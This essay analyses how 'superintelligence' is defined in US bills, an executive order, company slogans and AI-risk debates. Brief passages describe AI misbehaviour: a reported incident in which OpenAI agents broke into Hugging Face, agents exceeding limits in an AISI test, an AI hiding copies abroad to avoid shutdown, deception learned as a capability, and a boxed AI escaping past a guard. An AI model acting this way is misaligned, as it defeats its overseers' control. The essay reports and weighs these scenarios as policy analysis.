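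The sponsors changed the wording before introducing the bill three weeks later. Their press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines superintelligence as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or one that could destroy or disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing the federal government". The new definition no longer counts an AI that only matches people, requires "most domains" instead of "a broad range", and refers to overthrowing the government rather than undermining it.

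The new wording still does not specify which humans the AI has to exceed. The desk system exceeds every individual, so it qualifies whichever person is chosen. Astra is harder to classify because it might exceed a typical adult across most domains without exceeding the best specialist in each. A court would have to decide which comparison Congress meant.

The definition could determine whether someone goes to prison. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports penalties of up to 20 years for people who recklessly breach certain provisions, and companies could face "the corporate death penalty", according to the press release. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, so the developer of a borderline system would have a strong reason to challenge the definition.

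The second half of the definition resembles takeover-capable AI, but it doesn't require the AI itself to end up in control. Casar worries about superintelligence "wielded by the wrong humans" as well as about rogue AI, and an AI that helped a general overthrow the federal government would seem to fit the sponsors' wording. But it is odd to count the fall of one government as disempowering humanity, since people in other countries might barely notice it or might welcome it.

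The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports majorities of 259 to 173 or better in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs. Neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto by itself, and Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence.

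### Company slogans

In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders used "superintelligence" for a level of capability, describing future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought that within ten years AI might exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. The corporate standard is close to DeepMind's imaginary workforce, and the desk system would not meet it.

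Meta uses "superintelligence" mainly to describe a product it wants to offer. In *Personal Superintelligence* (2025), its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described an AI that would help you pursue your own goals, create things and be a better friend, perhaps through glasses that see what you see. He didn't say how capable it would have to be. A calendar with birthday reminders can also help you be a better friend, so these uses don't distinguish a superintelligence from an ordinary assistant.

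In Microsoft's term "humanist superintelligence", "humanist" describes what the system is for and what people allow it to do. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025) that the company wanted very advanced AI that always works in the service of people. He preferred systems built for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, to an unlimited and highly autonomous one. Microsoft could reach this goal with an AI that excelled at medicine and was useless at everything else. Bostrom would call that domain-specific superintelligence, but it would meet neither half of Sanders and Casar's definition unless it could somehow disempower humanity.

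A company can reasonably call a product or a goal "superintelligence", but announcing that it has achieved superintelligence can mislead readers. If Meta made that announcement, it could mean that its glasses were a commercial success, while a reader who knows the Statement on Superintelligence might think that a machine had surpassed humanity.

### The US government renames AI

President Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that American government documents would use "super" instead of "artificial". He said "artificial" makes intelligence "sound fake", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. Croxton (2026) described the change in Defense One's *'Super Intelligence'* as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

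Trump signed the executive order a week later. Its text, printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, justifies the name with the claim that "today's frontier systems" do far more than imitate parts of human intelligence. But the order then defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so a system doesn't need those abilities to qualify.

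That law, 15 U.S.C. § 9401, covers machine-based systems that pursue objectives set by people and "make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The systems must perceive their surroundings, build a model from what they perceive and use it to suggest what to do. A spam filter does this with email. A thermostat that learns a household's routine probably qualifies too, so the term "Super Intelligence" in a federal report can include a device that nobody would call God-like AI.

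The order has little legal effect so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute and places no duties on private companies. The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a legal definition that reflects the capabilities it praises. Only Congress could adopt such a definition. Arnold & Porter point out that a broader or narrower definition could change which products fall under laws that now refer to artificial intelligence. The order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal, and no draft seems to have become public by early December.

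In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term "super intelligence" mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking process, and companies might challenge it as compelled speech. If the rule survived, a company with a chatbot on its website might have to tell investors that it used super intelligence, and the term would then not distinguish that chatbot from superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

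Three other official uses of the term followed the UN speech. On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* apply to companies "training and deploying frontier models". These companies promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and a board committee. None of these promises depends on what "Super Intelligence" means. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*, a Czech news report from December, says the companies have agreed to have the teams and auditors in place by the end of 2026 and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027.

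In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Trump said its job is to make sure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (*Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'*, RadarOnline, 2026). A country can't continue to lead in a technology that nobody has built, so his statement makes sense only if "Super Intelligence" means AI in general.

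After Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, while the Chinese government called the same talks an AI dialogue. The two names refer to the same subject as long as the US uses the executive order's definition. But a diplomat who wanted to discuss banning superintelligence in MIRI's sense would have to explain that the ban wouldn't cover ordinary AI systems such as spam filters.

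### One system under every definition

The table applies each wording to the desk system, with DeepMind's definition added for comparison.

| Source | What the word names | Does the desk system count? |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | A level of capability | Yes if "all humans" means each person and its lead is significant, no if it means everyone together |
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Human-level capability, independence and danger | Not as built, but probably yes after an easy modification |
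| Sanders and Casar, 3 September | Capability at or above human level, or the power to disempower humanity | Yes |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September | Capability above human level, or the power to destroy or disempower humanity | Yes |
| MIRI's draft agreement | The ability to destroy humanity | Probably not |
| DeepMind | A level of capability above large groups of experts | No |
| OpenAI in 2023 | A level of capability far beyond AGI | Perhaps, but it can't do the work of a large corporation |
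| Meta | A product | It could be sold as one |
| Microsoft | An aim, with limits on autonomy | It stays within the limits, but Microsoft sets no level of capability |
| Executive order | All AI | Yes, as does a spam filter |
| White House accord | Nothing that affects the commitments | The accord doesn't decide it |

Whether the desk system counts as superintelligence under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill depends on the word "easily". The system acts only on request, so it fails the bill's first condition. But an engineer could write a short program that repeatedly prompts it for the next step and carries out the answer. This is much like the standing order that turns one of Bostrom's genies into something close to a sovereign. Improving AI software is also desk work, so the system would be better at it than any engineer if someone gave it its own code and enough computers. A developer would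 therefore have a weak defence if it argued that the system only does what it is asked to do.

The desk system also can't match a large organisation, but that makes no difference under the first half of either Sanders and Casar wording. Their ban would cover it even if it was perfectly safe. Supporters may think this is right, since they want to stop well before anything dangerous exists. But the ban would also cover an obedient system that might do enormous good, for example by giving every patient in a poor country better medical advice than a rich patient can buy today.

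MIRI's definition makes the opposite mistake more likely. It would not cover the desk system until someone worked out how to organise a million copies of it to outdo a large organisation. That might require changing only the software that passes messages between the copies, with no new training.

### Deciding before a system exists

A ban on *developing* superintelligence has to work before anyone can test the finished system. If inspectors examine a new system and find that it is superintelligent, its developer has already broken the law. Sanders and Casar seem to expect this could happen, since their proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. By then it might be too late, if the system could resist or someone had copied it.

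A regulator would need a list of domains, a score for the people being compared with the system, and a forecast of the new system's score to apply "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" in advance. Developers already make forecasts by training small models and extrapolating to larger ones. These forecasts are fairly accurate for a model's average error in predicting text, but less accurate for particular skills. A regulator could require tests at fixed points during training and stop the run if the scores rose faster than forecast.

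To apply the other half of the definition, on disempowering humanity, the regulator would need to know, besides a forecast of scores, who would use the system, which tools they would give it and how good everyone's defences would be when it was finished. A model might be legal while power companies had excellent security and illegal after they cut their security budgets, even though its developer hadn't changed it.

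"Easily modified" is simpler to test, at least on an earlier model of the same kind. The regulator could give five engineers a week to turn that model into an independent agent and see how far they got. The standard would be arbitrary, but developers could run the same test before committing to a larger model.

The Statement on Superintelligence needs a different kind of evidence, because its signatories would lift the ban once scientists agreed and the public approved. Surveys could measure both, but someone would have to choose which scientists to ask and whether a "broad consensus" required 60 percent of them to agree or 90 percent. Meta's and Microsoft's descriptions contain nothing a regulator could forecast, and the executive order needs no forecast because every AI system qualifies.

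Training compute, the number of operations that it takes to train a model, avoids most of this work. For a typical language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

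Drafters like to set limits on the number of operations used in training because a developer can calculate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against the number of chips. MIRI's draft bans training above 10²⁴ operations. The House version of Sanders and Casar's bill would pause work on systems that took at least 10²⁵, according to The Standard, and the duties in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill start above 10²⁶. A data centre with 10,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach these thresholds in about three days, a month and nearly ten months, respectively. The thresholds differ by a factor of a hundred, and nobody derived them from a definition of superintelligence.

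The amount of computing also becomes a less reliable measure of ability as methods improve. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every year. A system that would take 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over three years, and a fixed threshold would no longer cover it. The House bill would let the head of the new department adjust the figure each year. Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. This gives developers more certainty, but it also makes the threshold more likely to go out of date.

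Training thresholds also don't account for what happens after training. People can run a finished model for longer on each problem, connect it to new tools or run a million copies, and DeepMind's definition allows for both copies and speed. A small model that learned by imitating a large one can be far more capable than the computing used to train it would suggest, while some very large models are mediocre.

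Suppose the desk system took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Sanders and Casar's pause and MIRI's ban would both cover it. Hawley and Blumenthal's programme wouldn't, even though the system would probably count as an artificial superintelligence under their own bill's definition. Its developer could skip the tests that the senators designed to find such systems, while the developer of a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have to take part.

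A law can instead regulate an activity. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. A company doesn't have to define superintelligence to find out how much of its research its own AI does. But most AI developers already use AI to write code, so Trahan will have to define "little human involvement", and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge to avoid the rules.

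## Whether one word covers too many systems

Legislators have to choose a definition of superintelligence because a court may need to apply it. People who argue about AI risk rarely have to choose one, and some of them think the word leads them to misunderstand one another.

### From GPT-8 to a computer the size of Jupiter

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett complained that "superintelligence" covers a very wide range of abilities above the human level. His examples ran from a hypothetical GPT-8, a few generations beyond GPT-4, to a "Jupiter brain", an AI with the computing power of a gas giant turned into a computer. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6, so a GPT-8 may not be far off. But Jupiter has the mass of about ten billion billion data centres of 200,000 tonnes each, and nobody knows how to make a computer out of it.

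An argument that is sound for the Jupiter brain can fail for GPT-8. Here is one about deterrence:

1. People can deter an opponent only by threatening to do it serious harm.
2. People couldn't do serious harm to a superintelligence.
3. So people couldn't deter a superintelligence.

*AI Survival Stories*, part of a philosophical exchange about how humanity might survive powerful AI, argues more carefully that deterrence needs the two sides to be somewhat comparable in power, and that people may not be able to deter AIs vastly more powerful than they are.

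The second premise is hard to dispute for a Jupiter brain, because people have no weapon that could badly damage a machine that big and it wouldn't need anything from them. A GPT-8 would probably run in data centres that depend on people to make the chips and operate the power stations. Its owners could switch it off, so if it wanted to keep running, that threat would give it a reason to behave. The threat might still fail, for example if the system had hidden copies of itself abroad or didn't care whether it kept running. But the argument would then depend on those further facts, which don't follow from calling the system a superintelligence.

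The mistake is easiest to make when combining two arguments. Suppose a writer argues that superintelligence will arrive within ten years because AI models keep improving, and then that nobody could deter a superintelligence. These arguments don't show that people will face an AI they can't deter within ten years, because the first is plausible for something like GPT-8 and the second for something much closer to a Jupiter brain. The writer could connect them by claiming that a GPT-8 would soon design something far stronger, but that is a separate claim about how far and how fast AI can improve itself, and it needs its own evidence.

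Claims about what is possible have the same weakness. A writer quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* thought a language model the size of a Jupiter brain could probably do what was under discussion, but that this was possible only "in a very useless way".

A more exact threshold wouldn't solve Barnett's problem. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast of when AI will reach various milestones, gives an unusually exact one: at virtually all cognitive tasks, the gap between a superintelligence and the best humans must be at least twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional. If the median translator translates 500 words an hour and the best translates 1,000, a superintelligence would have to translate at least 2,000 at the same quality. (If the gaps are ratios instead of differences, the figure is 4,000.) A system that barely meets the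 threshold qualifies, and so does a Jupiter brain. Because the threshold sets only a minimum, a writer whose argument needs a system far above it still has to say so.

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel similarly worries that most classic arguments for AI catastrophe rely on fuzzy concepts, such as general intelligence and optimisation power, and on toy thought experiments. He is also concerned that the scenarios often involve a massive jump in a single system's abilities. If such a jump happened, Barnett's distinction would matter less, because the world might have a GPT-8 for only a few weeks before it had something far stronger. If AI improves gradually, people could live for decades with systems that are superintelligent in the weaker sense.

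### Believing in superintelligence

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn objected to asking whether someone "believes in superintelligence", arguing that the phrase combines many separate empirical issues into a single tribal marker dividing believers from non-believers. 1a3orn wanted people to stop using the words for a while and state specific predictions they disagree on, so that events could at least in theory prove somebody wrong.

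One reader asked what to call a particular view instead. It holds that an intelligence explosion could plausibly continue without slowing much after AI had matched the best human experts at nearly everything, and could then produce technology that people couldn't understand and that would crush theirs in a conflict. 1a3orn replied that this view shouldn't have a short name, because it combines about three claims and a short name would hide them. 1a3orn preferred to state the whole view and let the other person question each part.

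But repeating three claims every time is tedious, and other fields use short names for bundles of claims. Biologists use "natural selection" without confusion because they agree that it combines claims about variation, inheritance and survival. The people defending "superintelligence" didn't agree on what it covers. A second reader thought the term reasonable, but took a superintelligence to be anything that can do all the work of a person at a computer with no loss in performance. This definition can be checked, because superintelligence hasn't arrived if engineers and accountants still do anything besides take responsibility when things go wrong. It is also a much lower standard than the first reader's, since an AI could replace every accountant without inventing anything that people can't understand.

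The discussion involves at least five separate questions:

1. Can AI get far beyond the best human experts, or will progress slow down near their level?
2. How long would it take?
3. How much could the extra intelligence achieve, when experiments and construction take time?
4. Would the resulting technology defeat ours in a conflict?
5. Can large language models, the basis of today's leading systems, get there, or does it require a different kind of AI?

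People who doubt that superintelligence is near can still think it's worth discussing. A researcher who works on making superintelligence safe replied to *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, by the computer scientist Cal Newport. The researcher agreed that language models aren't on the path to superintelligence and that it won't arrive in the next five years, but strenuously disagreed that these were reasons to stop talking about it.

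A single yes or no can also hide what people disagree about. Suppose Ana gives a 90 percent chance that AI will go far beyond human experts, a 90 percent chance that it would then produce technology people can't understand, and a 30 percent chance that this technology would then defeat ours. Ben's figures are 30, 90 and 90 percent. Both give a 24 percent chance that all three will happen, so they would give the same survey answer. Yet Ana thinks superhuman AI is coming and people could probably withstand it, while Ben thinks it probably isn't coming but would be disastrous if it did.

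### Whether Amodei believes in it

The post *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence* led to an argument about whether Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, believes in superintelligence. Amodei has described the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". RobertM, who wrote the post, argued that people misunderstand Anthropic because they wrongly assume that Amodei believes in superintelligence. For RobertM, believing in it roughly means thinking that intelligence beyond the human level would greatly increase a system's ability to steer the world, and that people can practically build such a system.

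In an interview with the journalist Ross Douthat, Amodei spoke of "diminishing returns to intelligence". He said that in biology you sometimes just have to try things, and that new medicines have to get through the regulatory system. He thought it was a little sensationalistic to talk of using "a moon of computation" to make an AI god, though he thought AI would be the biggest thing that had ever happened to humanity.

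Several readers thought this showed that Amodei did believe in superintelligence but expected it to change the world more slowly than RobertM did. One of them quoted Bostrom's book, which distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together vastly outperform any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter. Amodei's country of geniuses could easily qualify as the collective form, and also as the speed form if its members think fast enough. RobertM seems to have had the quality form in mind. He admitted to using the word "sloppily" for a bundle of beliefs, and offered to use another name for the central one, that vast differences in intelligence can quickly produce results that look like magic.

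Readers still disagreed after separating the ideas that the word bundles together. One pointed out that people vary greatly in ability although every human brain runs on about 20 watts, which suggests that the point of diminishing returns is far above human ability. Another answered that you can't work out what a dog is from the laws of physics, so even an enormously intelligent machine would have to collect facts about the living things on Earth. The number of experiments it would need depends on biology and on the machine, and can't be determined from Bostrom's definitions or RobertM's.

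### Capabilities instead of intelligence

Part of the problem may be the word "intelligence". In *When discussing AI risks, talk about capabilities, not intelligence* (2023), Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, proposed using "capabilities" or "competence" instead when discussing catastrophic risks. A superintelligence would then be described as an AI with "superhuman capabilities".

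She gave several reasons. People associate intelligence with consciousness or human emotions, neither of which an AI needs to be dangerous. They also associate it more with mathematical skill than with political skill, although manipulation and deception may be more useful to a system trying to overpower people. And when an AI does something impressive, critics often reply that it has no "real understanding", which doesn't matter if the worry is about what it can do. A satirical passage quoted in *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* describes an AI that only "fake-plans" and takes "fake-actions" but causes real deaths.

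Krakovna didn't want to ban the word. She thinks it's useful to investigate whether AI systems understand the world, but she doesn't think the answer determines whether they are dangerous.

A reader objected that if the danger is an AI that is very good at deception, people will ask why anyone would build one. The usual answer is that developers train systems to be broadly useful, and deception would help with many goals, so the ability may appear without anyone intending it. The reader thought this answer made the argument about intelligence again. Krakovna agreed that people might wrongly assume each capability is separate and optional, but she expected that those who think developers can avoid building deceptive systems would be no more convinced by an argument about intelligence. Someone else gave the example of a chess program that might learn to feint just by getting better at chess.

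The objection seems right about general capability. One of Krakovna's two examples of a definition based on capabilities is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which Legg and Hutter offered as a definition of *intelligence*. It still leaves open which goals and environments should count, and how much. Another reader suggested alternating between several phrases, including "cognitive ability", because a robot arm's strength is also a capability but isn't what anyone is worried about.

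Her proposal works better for a specific ability. An examiner can test the claim "This system can break into a hospital's network" without a theory of intelligence. But "superhuman capabilities" could describe GPT-8 or a Jupiter brain, so the new phrase doesn't resolve Barnett's complaint.

### McDermott's G0034

The computer scientist Drew McDermott recommended a more drastic change of name in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976). Programmers usually name a part of a program after its purpose, which is sensible when everyone knows how to do the job. If a programmer calls something SORT, a colleague can easily check that it sorts. But if a researcher trying to write the first program that understands English calls its main loop UNDERSTAND, he has assumed what he was supposed to prove. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes McDermott's warning that such a researcher may mislead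 many people, "most prominently himself". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the warning in 2021, listing this kind of naming among several common fallacies about AI.

McDermott's remedy was to call the loop G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it understood something. *Truly Part of You* describes his similar test for programs that store facts as links between labels. A program might record that HAPPINESS is a STATE-OF-MIND, which looks like knowledge of psychology. If the programmer renames the second label G1073, the program works exactly as before, but "HAPPINESS is a G1073" no longer looks like knowledge.

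The test also works on arguments. "A superintelligence would escape from any box" sounds plausible because the name suggests a mind that can overcome any obstacle. If the sentence is changed to "A G0034 would escape from any box," the reader has to ask what a G0034 is. The writer might answer that it is a program as good as the best human hackers and negotiators, running as ten thousand copies, and that the box lets it exchange text with one guard. The reader can then ask what the guard can open and who watches the guard.

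Disparaging names can mislead people just as badly. McDermott remarked that if researchers had called machine translation "word-by-word text manipulation", they might still be getting government money for it. Calling a language model "autocomplete" likewise suggests limits without showing that the model has them.

### A clumsy name or the established one

People who want to discuss a particular kind of AI need a usable name for it, and a code like G0034 won't work in public debate. Raemon, who had proposed "overwhelming superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than humanity as a whole, advised protecting a specific concept by giving it a clunky name that nobody will want to use in casual conversation. A short, attractive word takes constant effort to defend, because other people will have good reasons to use it for something else. Raemon thought many people would want to discuss weaker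 kinds of superintelligence, and that trying to make them choose a different word was doomed.

One commenter asked why anyone should give up plain "superintelligence" so quickly, when Bostrom's definition was well known and people had only very recently begun using the word for systems that beat most humans at some tasks. Another agreed that finer distinctions were needed but objected to changing vocabulary to keep ahead of social media hype. This commenter said the practice had produced ridiculous terms such as "AIdon'tkilleveryoneism", a name for efforts to stop AI from killing everyone, though someone else liked that name. The same commenter argued that people who are trying to think clearly should keep the words that suit them and let everyone else misuse theirs.

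Raemon answered that hype wasn't the main reason. If most researchers end up studying weaker systems, anyone who reserves "superintelligence" for overwhelmingly powerful ones will have to explain that usage at the start of every conversation, even with other researchers. Another reader thought the old meaning felt right, because Superman isn't just slightly stronger than the strongest man, but still favoured switching to a narrower term because marketing was steadily taking over the old one.

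The history of "AGI" supports Raemon's prediction about attractive words, but gives less support to the idea that clumsiness protects a term. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, describes AGI as a "fuzzy cloud" in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026). In the early 2000s the term distinguished a distant goal from the narrow programs of the time, such as those that recognised zip codes, and nobody needed to know its exact boundaries. The best systems are now inside the cloud, so some serious people claim that AGI has arrived while others think it is a decade or more away. "Artificial general intelligence" was not a catchy phrase, but companies adopted it once it was useful to them, and they could do the same with "overwhelming superintelligence".

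Toner thinks "superintelligence" is still useful because the systems it describes are still far off. One of her readers disagreed, saying that misleading definitions had already appeared. The reader seems to be right, since Meta uses the word for a personal assistant and the White House uses a version of it for all AI. Toner would rather name a milestone, such as AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips, or a civilisation whose energy output grows tenfold every year. Milestones can be vague too, but energy output leaves less room for dispute than a broad term like "superintelligence".

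Barnett thinks that people can learn to use words more carefully, as lawyers, scientists and analytic philosophers have, if they have an incentive. A reader who had spent almost a decade in advertising agencies replied that people there complained about terminology all the time, but it never got fixed. Another reader pointed out that scientists are much more precise in their papers than in lectures and private letters. That seems a reasonable standard for this subject too. People writing a forecast or a law should specify which system they mean, even if they speak more loosely in conversation.

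### Which disagreements are about facts

One way to test whether a disagreement is only about a word is to replace the word with a description that both sides accept. If they then agree, they only needed a definition. By this test, the question of whether Amodei's country of geniuses "is" a superintelligence is only about the word. So is any dispute over Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that modern humans are already superintelligent compared with their distant ancestors, because nobody disputes what modern humans can do.

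The desk system beats every individual at office work but can't match a large organisation. Two senators could agree on everything it can do and still disagree about whether a ban should cover it, because they weigh its risks and benefits differently. Their disagreement wouldn't be about the meaning of a word, so they would have to settle it before a definition could record their decision.

Sometimes people share a definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra, editor of the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence*, rejected the writer Dean Ball's claim that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's definition of AGI. That definition requires systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Part of the dispute is about how to count "most". A list of jobs would settle that part, but someone would still have to find out how well the model did them.

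Survey answers can also vary for reasons that have little to do with either meanings or facts. The AI Futures Project notes that in a 2023 survey of AI academics, the median date for AGI depended on the definition. It was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 2116 for machines that could do every occupation. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the definitions alone can't explain the 69-year gap. Many respondents probably hadn't thought about the question for long.

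The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI transforms the world within a few years, disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mostly about facts. The two sides wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), so they evidently understand each other well enough to say where they differ. The forecasters expect radical change within a decade, possibly including superintelligence and swarms of solar collectors around the Sun, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual, year-on-year improvement. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasters trace their biggest disagreement to whether AI will begin to improve itself recursively within two to ten years.

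Narayanan's reasons for doubting a sudden change are also about the world. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with Cotra, she describes his idea that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before developers can learn from the failures. Developers have to wait for that data, and the public may not want to be test subjects. People could test this idea by measuring how long new AI products take to become reliable after they first work in a laboratory, and whether the delay is shrinking.

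A forecaster who uses an exact definition can still be unsure when superintelligence will arrive. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the *AI 2027* forecasters, ran the AI Futures Project's model with his own assumptions. It gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence, by the project's definition, would arrive within three years of AI that could do all of a leading developer's coding. Lifland raised this to 60 percent, largely because the model leaves out AI's effect on making chips and on the wider economy.

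## What religious language does to its audience

Even when a writer defines "superintelligence" exactly, the word itself can affect readers. Critics say that grand or religious descriptions of AI make its arrival seem inevitable, excuse reckless experiments and encourage people to obey machines. Defenders say that plain words would hide how much is at stake. Researchers could test these claims by changing the words and measuring how people react. Nobody seems to have published such a test for "God-like AI" or "superintelligence", but several studies come close.

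### O'Sullivan on inevitability

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in English and digital humanities at University College Cork, argues in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) that talk of superintelligence favours the companies trying to build it. He points out that the people who warn about it most loudly are often racing to create it. If people believe that only a few experts can protect them from a dangerous machine, those experts seem indispensable and can ask for enormous investment, light regulation and control over the big decisions.

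O'Sullivan thinks repeating the prediction makes the machine's arrival seem certain. Since at least the mid-twentieth century, people have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. A forecast of five to twenty years is near enough to justify spending billions now, but far enough off that nobody has to answer for it yet if it's wrong. Investors fund what they expect to happen, researchers follow the money, and governments hesitate to regulate. Other approaches to AI are left short of money and staff, so the forecast may come true partly because people believed it.

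He thinks vocabulary contributes to this. Once people say "artificial general intelligence" where they used to say "artificial intelligence", "superintelligence" sounds like the next step. Calling "alignment" the central problem assumes that superhuman AI will exist and that the difficulty is technical rather than political. He also argues that people pay too little attention to what AI does now. In Amazon's warehouses, for example, handheld devices plan workers' routes and monitor their bathroom breaks.

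Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give some support to the point about vocabulary by describing intelligence as a "thick" concept, meaning that the word both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. If they are right, "superintelligence" can make a machine sound desirable before anyone has decided whether it is worth building. But they warn that sceptics of AGI may treat the people they criticise as more alike than they are.

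O'Sullivan's essay has this problem. Both the Statement on Superintelligence and Sanders and Casar's bill use the word to demand a ban, which would be pointless if superintelligence were inevitable. Trump uses almost the same word to promise that America will lead. So the word alone can't be enough to make people feel they have no choice, although hearing it from a confident executive might be.

His evidence about governments is also hard to interpret, because it shows what they worried about but not whether rhetoric caused the worry. He cites President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which placed its strongest obligations on the most capable models, and a British taskforce on extreme risks. Officials may have tried ChatGPT and been surprised. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, nearly a year before the essay came out.

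Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one part of the argument, the claim that talk of future catastrophe distracts people from present harms, in three preregistered experiments (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). The 10,800 participants read headlines about AI catastrophe, AI's present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about ordinary readers, but weaker evidence about legislators and funders, who have limited time and money and are O'Sullivan's main concern. The experiments also didn't isolate the effect of the word "superintelligence", because the headlines differed in their whole message, not just in that word.

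Much of the religious language in O'Sullivan's essay is his own. He writes of "machine godhood", and of Sam Altman bearing the burden of creating "God-like intelligence", but in the sentence he quotes, Altman says only that OpenAI wants AGI to benefit all of humanity. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, likewise mocks the enthusiasts with the heading "The AGI Coming is Nigh!" (Eschatology is the part of theology that deals with the end of the world.) A count of religious words in articles about AI would therefore include many critics along with the believers.

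### Newport's "digital God"

In September 2026, several Anthropic employees said online that the kind of AI they were building could kill billions of people within a few years. Cal Newport replied in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, but that trying to build one already does damage. He argues that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about the harm they cause along the way.

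Newport's example is the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He says OpenAI took a common kind of software agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many copies behind poor barriers, all to do well on a hacking test. He compares this to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto the interstate in the hope that one will win a navigation contest before it crashes. He thinks the company probably excused the risk because it served "the far grander goal of summoning a digital God".

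Newport doesn't quote anyone at OpenAI using that phrase. His argument is about what developers believe, and it could be true even if none of them used religious words. He also admits that OpenAI may have wanted a high score because it hoped to sell shares to the public. His sources have persuaded him that ideology matters more than money, but outsiders can't easily check this.

Agents also went beyond their limits in a July test by AISI, which isn't trying to build a god or win a race. Unclear instructions and too much internet access can cause this without any ideology. One of Newport's readers argued that developers have to test long-running, unsupervised agents because rivals and criminals will use them that way anyway. That seems a good reason to run such tests, but it doesn't justify weak barriers.

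Dario Amodei, whose company Newport also criticises, warned in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that describing technical goals in religious terms is dangerous. He and Newport therefore agree about the language but disagree about what AI is likely to become. Amodei still has enormous expectations of AI, and if Newport is right that such beliefs cause recklessness, avoiding religious language won't prevent it.

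### Uyar on obedience

In *ASI as the New God*, Uyar (2024) argues that people may come to treat a superintelligent machine as infallible. The paper matches computing ability with omnipotence, access to data with omniscience, and a presence on every connected device with omnipresence. Uyar claims only that people would see the machine as having unlimited power, not that it really would.

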